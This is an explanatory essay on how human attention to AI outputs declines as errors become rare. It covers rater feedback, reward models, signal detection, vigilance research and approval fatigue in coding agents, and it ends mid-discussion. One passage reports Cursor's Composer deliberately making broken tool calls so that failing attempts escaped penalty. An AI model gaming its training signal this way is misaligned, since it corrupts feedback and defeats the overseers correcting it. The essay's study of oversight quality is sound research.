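# Declining human attention in AI supervision and the quality of feedback

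## How people supervise AI and how their judgements become training data

Developers rely on people to judge what AI systems produce. Raters label, compare or approve outputs. Supervisors watch an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) while it runs, and can correct or stop it. These judgements keep bad outputs from going any further. When developers record the judgements, they also become feedback for training later versions of the system. Both uses depend on people catching errors, but people tend to catch a smaller share of errors, or to stop looking, once errors become rare.

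Suppose a rater accepts or rejects each of 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. The developer then improves the system, and the same rater reviews another 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The error rate p, the share of outputs that are wrong, has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01. A rater with perfect attention would reject 1,000 outputs in the first batch and 100 in the second. The developer should therefore hope to see a steep fall in rejections, but rejections would also fall steeply if the rater had stopped reading the outputs.

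### Labels, approvals and corrections

A label is a judgement of one output, such as right or wrong, thumbs up or thumbs down, or a score from 1 to 5. A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs for the same request is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and the comparison records only that preference.

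Some interfaces record more than which of two answers a person prefers, such as the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of one answer over the other before training, so the training data no longer distinguishes a confident judgement from a near-guess. Language models now do much of this judging, and some developers send people only the items that are hard to label. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

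Approvals come from people who are using an agent for their own work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It also presents plans, which the user can reject. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have started by default in a mode where an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones. The approval prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

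An approval mainly serves to let an AI's work go ahead, but it often becomes training data too. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train its models on the outputs that users of its Copilot assistant accept or modify, and on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users on the free and individual plans can opt out, and business accounts are exempt. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its autocomplete model on the suggestions that users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain put the model's traffic at more than 400 million requests a day.

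The same company does something similar with its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Software in the editor turns users' reactions into reward signals, and the company adjusts the model's weights to fit them, tests the result for regressions and ships it. Reactions to the new version feed the next cycle. These users are mostly trying to get code written. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that users of agents in general have to pursue a goal, prevent harm and authorise consequential actions all at once, and that the same clicks may serve as training data.

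Live corrections are best known from robotics and automated driving. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes systems in which the supervisor decides when to take over from systems in which software prompts the supervisor to do so. In both, a takeover can prevent a failure, and it provides an example of the right action in a situation the robot was handling badly.

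In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a human operator monitors each robot and takes the controls when it needs correcting. The system stores successful runs whole and marks whether the operator or the robot's own program chose the action in each frame. It uses only the stretches in which the operator chose every action as training targets.

Inattention affects training data differently depending on the form of feedback. A rater comparing two answers may overlook a flaw and pick the worse one, which adds a false preference to the dataset. If the developer counts approvals as success, a bad command that a user approves without reading is recorded as a good one. If someone supervising a robot looks away when they should take over, the data contains no correction to learn from.

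### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model produces too many answers during training for people to judge every one. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgements and use it to score outputs in place of a human rater. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the judgements are comparisons between outputs, it works as follows.

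1. The language model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
2. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that returns a single number. This number is the reward, r(A) for the first answer and r(B) for the other.
3. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two rewards into a probability that a rater prefers A to B. It is the logistic function of their difference:

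   P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

4. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair it reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).
5. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, training tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

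When two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. In training, the strength of a comparison's push on the reward difference equals the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite choice. If A already leads by two points, a rater who mistakenly picks B narrows the gap with a push of 0.88, about seven times the 0.12 push that widens it when a rater picks A. A few mistakes on easy pairs can therefore undo a good deal of careful work, at least until other raters outvote them.

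The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the result. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. This matters more as errors become rarer. If the 10,000 outputs in the opening case are paired at random, about 900 of the 5,000 pairs contain one wrong and one correct output when p is 0.10, but only about 99 do when p is 0.01. In nearly all the other pairs, the rater chooses between two correct outputs on style or completeness, and learns to expect no errors.

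Accept-or-reject labels don't require raters to compare outputs in pairs. The developer can train a model to predict the probability that an output is correct, using the rater's verdict as the target. If the rater accepts a wrong output, the model is trained on it as an example of a correct one.

Developers have to collect preference data repeatedly. Lambert explains that the data work best when they come from recent versions of the model in training, because models differ in how they write and fail. Each new batch that raters judge therefore comes from a better model.

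### Checking as a detection task

A person checking AI must pick out a rare signal against noise, a task psychologists have long studied. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this idea to detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) extends it to monitoring in general, in which overseers notice and interpret cues, accumulating evidence until it warrants stepping in.

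A person reviewing AI outputs can make a miss, which is accepting a wrong output, or a false alarm, which is rejecting a correct one. How often each happens depends on the person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and their criterion, which is how much evidence of error they need before they reject an output.

The standard model expresses sensitivity and the criterion as numbers. It assumes that each output gives the rater some impression of wrongness, which varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for correct outputs and d′ (pronounced "d prime") for wrong ones. Sensitivity is d′, the distance between the two averages. The criterion is a threshold k, and the rater rejects any output whose impression of wrongness exceeds it. If Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the rater misses a share Φ(k − d′) of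 wrong outputs and rejects a share 1 − Φ(k) of correct ones.

With d′ = 2.5 and k = 1.5, a rater misses 16% of the wrong outputs and rejects 6.7% of the correct ones. That gives 159 misses and 601 false alarms in the first batch, and 16 misses and 661 false alarms in the second. In the second batch, this quite capable rater rejects almost eight correct outputs for every wrong one caught. The rater's error rates are the same in both batches, but correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by much more in the second.

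The criterion has little effect on comparisons, since the rater has to choose one answer however weak the evidence. It matters a great deal for approvals and live corrections, because doing nothing is always an option. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between failures that a count of misses treats as the same. The cue may never have reached the screen, the supervisor may have seen it and misread it, or the supervisor may have understood it but lacked the authority or time to step in. Urging people to concentrate would not fix these problems, because none of them is a failure of attention.

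### Four meanings of declining attention

"Declining attention" covers at least four changes: people fail to notice errors, demand more evidence before rejecting an output, choose not to look, or give less feedback. The table applies each change to the second batch, which has 100 wrong outputs and 9,900 correct ones. The numbers are invented so that each change leaves the developer with about 50 wrong outputs caught instead of 84.

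| What changes | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, no judgement | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (d′ = 2.5, k = 1.5) | 84 | 16 | 0 | 661 |
| Rater notices less (d′ falls to 1.5) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 661 |
| Rater demands more evidence (k rises to 2.5) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 61 |
| Rater reads 60% at random, accepts the rest unread | 50 | 50 | 0 | 397 |
| Rater reads all, records 60% of verdicts at random | 50 | 10 | 40 | 397 |

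A rater who fails to notice errors has lost sensitivity, meaning that errors look to them like everything else. Breaks may help, and so may a display that makes the relevant evidence easier to see.

Someone who demands more evidence before reporting a problem can still be as good at detecting problems as before. They have the same impression that something is wrong but don't act on it, perhaps because the last fifty such impressions were mistaken. False alarms then fall along with catches, as the last column shows. It is not clear that rest would shift this threshold, but changing what the person expects to find, or the consequences they face for a miss, might. Researchers have to work out whether a higher threshold or a reduced ability to detect problems lies behind the prevalence effect (people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare) and the vigilance decrement (detection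 falls the longer a person monitors), because the miss rate alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Reviewers who choose not to look are saving effort, which is sometimes sensible because reading takes time and the system is nearly always right. This includes automation complacency, where people check a system less because it has been reliable, and approval fatigue, where they accept requests unread after many routine ones. Being better at spotting errors doesn't help reviewers who don't read the work, so the remedies are to change the number of requests, which ones reach a person, and the rewards for reading them. One warning sign that Mitchell and colleagues propose is a drop in the time spent on each review while the approval rate stays constant.

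People can also give less feedback even when they judge as well as ever. A user may see a bad suggestion and fix it by hand without reporting it. The product may also ask less often. Jackson and colleagues expect that as Composer takes on longer tasks, its users will return only every few hours. Their verdicts will then be rarer, but clearer because they will concern a finished piece of work. The remedy in these cases is to make reporting easier or to ask at better moments.

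A developer who counts silence as acceptance cannot tell the last two rows of the table apart, because both then show 50 wrong outputs rejected, 50 accepted and 397 false alarms. The developer also has to log whether the rater opened the output, since one of these raters needs a reason to read and the other needs an easier way to answer.

Dropping unjudged cases from the data is also risky, as Cursor found in automated training. The company at first discarded examples in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never be penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

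## Why people miss rare errors and tire of watching

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. It can occur even when people are trying hard to find them, and it can appear early in a session. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection during a long watch, and it builds up even if targets keep appearing at the same rate. To tell the two apart, researchers either vary how common targets are across sessions of similar length, or keep the frequency constant and compare the start of a session with the end.

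### Searching for rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner published the best-known demonstration of the prevalence effect. They asked people to search displays somewhat like the X-ray images at an airport checkpoint. Observers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

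Wolfe and colleagues suspected that people were giving up too soon. After many empty displays, observers ended their searches faster and faster, sometimes before they had looked long enough to find a target. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because when Wolfe's group penalised very fast answers in a later experiment, people slowed down and still missed many rare targets. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the abstract of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. False alarms rose, yet people were no quicker to answer that a target was present, so they seem to have changed how much evidence they wanted. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes both changes as part of the effect, with observers demanding more evidence before they report a target and giving up sooner when they have found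 nothing.

A particular kind of error can be much rarer than the overall error rate suggests. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection rose with the logarithm of frequency, so each halving of an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

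Some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise, but the pattern is still worrying for AI review, because a model that is wrong 1% of the time may make a dozen kinds of error. A reviewer might see an outdated fact every day and a dangerous command twice a year.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from missing rare errors. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal workload, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, half of them with cancer. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. Radiologists may also have been more willing to report a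 cancer in the later session because there was no risk of recalling a healthy patient.

Other studies of medical images did not find that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

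### Road hazards and the role of feedback

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, tested whether the effect extends to moving scenes that people see only briefly. Licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said after each one whether it showed a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Everyone completed one session with common hazards and another, on a different day, with rare ones. In the first four experiments, which had 16 participants each, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in the common session and 4% in the rare one. The fifth experiment had 32 participants and used rates of 10% and 1%.

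| Experiment | Missed when hazards were common | Missed when hazards were rare |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feedback after every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| 2. No feedback on individual clips | 23.6% | 26.6% |
| 3. Feedback only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% |
| 4. Full feedback, with a chance to correct each answer | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| 5. Full feedback, hazards in 10% or 1% of clips | 36.6% | 56.9% |

In the first experiment, misses more than doubled when hazards were rare, while false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Sensitivity, d′, was 2.31 when hazards were common and 2.53 when they were rare, a difference that could be due to chance. The drivers could still tell hazards from ordinary traffic, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. The miss rate at 1% prevalence is less precise than the others because each person saw only five hazards in that session, so a single miss changed their rate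 by 20 percentage points.

The fourth experiment tested whether people missed rare hazards because they were pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit. The program gave them a second chance to respond, which should have let them catch such slips, but they still missed more hazards when hazards were rare. In the fifth experiment, half the people first read a warning that observers often miss rare events and that it was important to look for them. The warning made no significant difference.

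Fleck and Mitroff had found the opposite. Their participants looked for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects, and half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key. People without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. People with the key missed 4% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed the tools but answered too quickly. Each group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% among those with the key could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant. People are also likely to be surer that they saw a hammer than of what they saw in a glimpse of traffic. Being able to change an answer probably helps most when people already know that they pressed the wrong key.

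In the road experiments, the difference in results between 4% and 50% prevalence almost disappeared when people received no feedback. Feedback shows people how rare hazards are and how many of their alarms were mistaken.

When targets become rare, people who get no feedback may even become more likely to report one. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted coloured patches into blue and purple. As blue patches became rare, people started calling ambiguous ones blue. In later work by Lyu and colleagues, people who got feedback on each answer instead became less likely to report a target.

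However, the prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large effect, perhaps because participants could see how rarely tools appeared. A follow-up to the road experiments, *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, found a smaller but significant effect when drivers got no feedback. It also found that drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare.

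### Missing most errors without being careless

Part of the prevalence effect occurs even when raters pay full attention. In the detection model from the previous section, let x be how wrong an output seems to the rater. Suppose the rater reads every output and wants to minimize the total harm from rating mistakes.

1. The height of the wrong outputs' bell curve at x, divided by the height of the correct outputs' curve, is e^(d′x − d′²/2). A strong impression makes this ratio large.
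2. Before reading, the odds that an output is wrong are p/(1 − p). After reading, the odds are that number times the ratio in step 1.
3. Let a miss cost M and a false alarm cost F. The rater should reject the output when the odds in step 2, multiplied by M, exceed F.
4. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

   k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

With d′ = 2, this threshold leads to the following miss and false-alarm rates.

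| Error rate p | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold k | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

If accepting a wrong output and rejecting a correct one are equally bad, the rater does best by maximising accuracy. The rater then misses 16% of errors when half the outputs are wrong, but 90% when one in a hundred is. In a batch of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, the rater catches about 10 errors and rejects about 5 correct outputs, making 95 mistakes, compared with 100 for someone who accepts the whole batch unread. A developer who scores raters on accuracy alone therefore gives them almost no reason to read the outputs.

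In the last row, a miss is treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At p = 0.01, the odds against an error are 99 to 1, so this weighting cancels them exactly. The logarithm becomes ln 1 = 0, and the threshold returns to 1. The rater again misses only 16% of errors, but now rejects about 1,570 correct outputs in the batch, or roughly 19 for every error caught.

People seem to move their thresholds less than they would if they followed the formula. Judging by the figures from the first road experiment, drivers raised theirs from about 1.4 to 2.3 when hazards became rare. To maximise accuracy, they would have had to go from about 1.2 to 2.5, which would have made them miss about half the rare hazards rather than 40%. So a shift of this size doesn't by itself show that the drivers were careless.

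Raising the stakes probably would not fully undo the effect of rarity on people's thresholds. Kosovicheva and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which payoffs shifted thresholds less than prevalence did. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted, although unequal rewards did help people find rare targets.

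Changing what people have recently seen may work better. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Detection of rare targets improved only when the group inserted bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches where targets were rare. False alarms also rose, as expected if the bursts lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target. Planting known errors in a rater's work relies on a similar idea.

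### Mackworth's clock

Research on long watches began during the Second World War, when British airmen searching their radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

Mackworth built a device with a pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants therefore had to watch for a long time and spot rare targets. Because the rate of skips was fixed, rarity alone can't explain why people did worse later in the session.

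Detections fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies chapter. A 30-minute break restored performance completely. In later experiments, performance usually reached its lowest level within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15.

In one version of Mackworth's experiment, participants also waited for a telephone call. After an hour a caller encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Shalev describes the message as motivating. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review of the field, attributes the recovery to the interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted and encouraged participants, so this result alone can't show which mattered. In another version, Mackworth told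 participants to be on high alert whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone. This did not help, so the interruption is the more likely explanation.

People also detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also makes detection worse, because people can no longer rest between events. The evidence on complex tasks is mixed. In one experiment, monitoring three displays made detection decline more over time, but experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals found little or no decline over several hours. Even when detection held steady, people in those experiments missed signals throughout.

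### What declines during a watch

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Watchers might become less able to tell signals from noise, need stronger evidence before reporting a signal, or stop paying attention for short stretches.

Broadbent and Gregory found evidence for a rising threshold. In their 1965 experiments, a light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and people judged whether each flash was slightly brighter than usual and said whether they were sure. Their d′ showed no sign of falling over the watch. Baddeley and Colquhoun found a similar result in 1969 with rows of six disks, one of which was occasionally a little larger. Correct detections and false alarms both tended to fall over time, while d′ held steady. Detections and false alarms were also lower when targets were rarer.

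The threshold could be rising because of the prevalence effect, as people learn how rare the signals are. The National Academies chapter suggests this explanation, which fits the finding that people who first practise with frequent signals detect more later, whether signals are then common or rare. A practice session full of errors may therefore make raters look better than they will be after months on the job.

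In 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity instead. Their participants watched a steadily moving clock hand and reported brief pauses. Their d′ fell during the watch, even in a version where they had to choose which of several options contained the signal. A reluctance to report signals can't explain that decline, because everyone had to choose an option. The National Academies chapter concluded that true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or people have to hold information in memory.

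More recent work has questioned even that conclusion. In many vigilance experiments, people raise almost no false alarms. If they become more reluctant to report signals, their false alarm rate can barely fall, so the drop in detections registers as lost sensitivity in the standard formulas.

Lapses of attention can distort the formulas' estimates in a different way. A rater who daydreams through 40% of outputs and accepts them gets the same results as the rater in the previous section's table who left 40% unread. Both catch 50% of errors and reject 4.0% of correct outputs. From those rates, the formulas estimate a d′ of about 1.8 and a threshold of about 1.75, instead of the true 2.5 and 1.5. The rater appears to have become less sensitive and more cautious about rejecting outputs, although neither changed while they were paying attention.

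Jerison and Pickett proposed in 1963 that a watcher decides from moment to moment whether to attend, and *The vigilance decrement* treats this as a real possibility. Logging which outputs a person opened would miss lapses in which they stare at the screen while thinking about something else.

### Annotators over several weeks

Annotation projects can last for weeks, much longer than a laboratory vigilance test. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, almost always as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

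The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was consistent for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but the evidence is thin. If the final labels for the whole dataset came in random order, the average run would already be about 1.6. An annotator who came to prefer "neutral" would also produce longer runs.

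As the project went on, the students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. But they sped up most while agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most after their pace had levelled off. The strongest predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the three had labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last.

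Those gaps grew in the later batches, which overlapped with tests and assignment deadlines, so the data can't separate tiredness from shifting standards or scattered working hours. An agreement of 0.98 is high enough to suggest that students who worked at the same time may have talked to each other, although the software didn't show them one another's labels. Agreement measures consistency, so the fall in agreement can't be used to work out how many labels were wrong.

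### From images to text and code

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments typically use signals that soon disappear, whereas a baggage screener's image stays on display until the screener moves on. An AI's written answer or code change also stays on display. The prevalence experiments are therefore a better guide to a rater's work, and the vigilance experiments to that of a supervisor watching a robot or an agent in real time.

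An error in text or code can be harder to recognise than a hammer in an image of a suitcase, because a false claim can look exactly like a true one to a reader who doesn't know the subject. The formula for the best threshold suggests that rarity does more harm when errors are hard to recognise. If 1% of items contain errors, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, a rater with d′ = 3 misses 51% of the errors, while one with d′ = 1 misses almost all of them. Automated tests, links to sources and other aids that make errors easier to recognise should therefore help a good deal when errors are rare.

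People who supervise AI also get different amounts of feedback on their judgments. A programmer who stops an agent and finds that the command was harmless learns to be less suspicious next time. Kosovicheva and colleagues think drivers may learn the same thing each time they find they had no need to brake. A rater who never hears whether their labels were right might instead start rejecting answers for smaller and smaller faults, like the people sorting coloured patches. The rejection rate would then stay level while the model improved.

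The experiments described in the section on training data, in which people label images of blood cells, are closer to a rater's job. Researchers could measure the effect directly for AI output by giving reviewers answers or code of equal difficulty and varying only the share that is wrong, say from 50% to 10% to 1%. They would need to run the experiment with and without feedback, and count false alarms as well as misses.

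## Why people check reliable AI less

Participants in the experiments on rare targets were trying to find the targets. Someone who reviews AI output at work also decides how hard to look, and every check takes time they could spend on something else. Automation complacency and approval fatigue can both start with this decision.

Suppose an AI's output is wrong with probability p, and a check that takes the reviewer c in time and effort catches an error with probability q, preventing harm H. The check prevents pqH of harm on average, so it is worth making if pqH is greater than c. When the AI improves and p falls to a tenth of what it was, each check prevents a tenth as much harm on average but takes the same time and effort.

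*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a similar choice, in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own. They accept if the AI's chance of being right is higher than their own chance minus an adjustment for effort. The adjustment is the value to them of avoiding the effort, divided by the value of being right instead of wrong. If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much as being right instead of wrong, someone who would be right 95% of the time accepts the answer of an AI that is right 90% of the time, because 90% is more than 85%.

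A complacent person can accept an AI's answer while believing that they could do better themselves, whereas a deferential person looks at the answer, has doubts, and decides that the AI probably knows better. Counting accepted errors doesn't distinguish complacency from deference, so researchers also have to record what people looked at and for how long.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on the candidates' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that tests adults' skills, so he knew how good each candidate really was.

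Some recruiters had no AI. The others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a benchmark that always gave the correct answer. Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how accurate their tool was, describing the benchmark as more than 99% accurate. They judged four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned each time whether they were right. The remaining 32 applications determined a bonus of up to $20, on top of hourly pay that averaged about $40. The results cover the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

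| AI tool | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10, including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Always right | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% | 7.84 |

The recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not open reliably more sections of each application, so they seem to have spent the extra time reading or thinking.

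Dell'Acqua's main claim, that recruiters with the better tool judged candidates less accurately, has weaker support. The accuracy of the two groups' interview decisions differed by one percentage point, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on the scale that also counts recruiters' confidence, but its p-value was 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusted for.

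The title also overstates the better tool's effect. Recruiters with the better tool or the perfect one spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. The experiment shows that people work harder when they distrust their AI, but it doesn't clearly show that they work less when they trust it. Even the recruiters who knew that their tool was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and all of those rejections were mistakes.

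The table also implies that recruiters with the 85% tool caught about half of its errors. The tool makes 15 errors in 100 applications, and recruiters must have overruled about 8 of them to follow it 74% of the time and still be right 74.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, recruiters with the 75% tool overruled about 24 of its 25 errors, along with 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. Such a large difference in errors caught would be strong evidence for Dell'Acqua's theory, but it is hard to believe that people who were right only 72% of the time on their own caught nearly all of the 75% tool's errors. The figure for how often they followed the tool may be too low.

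Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have scored 85% by copying it, so they needed to intervene less. He also notes that Dell'Acqua changed the wording of the instructions along with the accuracy figure, describing one tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes" and the other as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins expects the difference in time to replicate, but not the difference in accuracy.

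Dell'Acqua also gives a mathematical argument for why better AI could lead to worse decisions. In his model, a person sees the AI's recommendation and can then make an effort to find out the right answer for certain. They do so only if the recommendation is likely enough to be wrong to justify the effort. With a useless AI they always make the effort, and with a perfect AI they never need to, so they are always right in both cases. With an AI in between, they sometimes accept the recommendation without checking, and some of those decisions are wrong. Accuracy therefore falls and then recovers as the AI improves. The model assumes that effort always reveals the right answer, which was far from true of the recruiters. Dell'Acqua expects accuracy to dip even without that assumption, though a useless AI would then not lead to perfect decisions.

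Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) concluded in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants its staff to put in effort may choose to invest less in making its AI reliable.

Both imperfect tools in the experiment were far less reliable than an AI that errs 1% of the time. The recruiters worked for about an hour and knew their tool's accuracy from the start, so the experiment can't show how trust builds over months of good results.

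### Approving commands unread

Claude Code can ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day, and Anthropic thinks that most of these requests are for safe, routine commands. Users approve 97% of the requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% of commands deserved to be stopped, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove it either, because people may reject a good plan when they wanted something else.

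Users' settings are better evidence of a deliberate choice. By June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let practically any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

To test whether people read the requests they get, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not what it measured. In each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

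Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the beginning. Fatigue built up during the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving requests, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose.

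These results make it hard to argue for human approval of every command. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own systems might do better than the testers, but figures from real use don't suggest they do much better. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two sets of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

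### What people do when they check

People who use AI regularly often say they chose to check it less. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 users, one of whom recalled examining an AI's work at first and then concluding, "I can offload this." Another knew that skipping checks was bad practice and called it a problem of discipline. But some didn't notice they had stopped paying attention until something went wrong, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

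Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In each group of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic tests fail, and one with a silent defect that did not. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with results.

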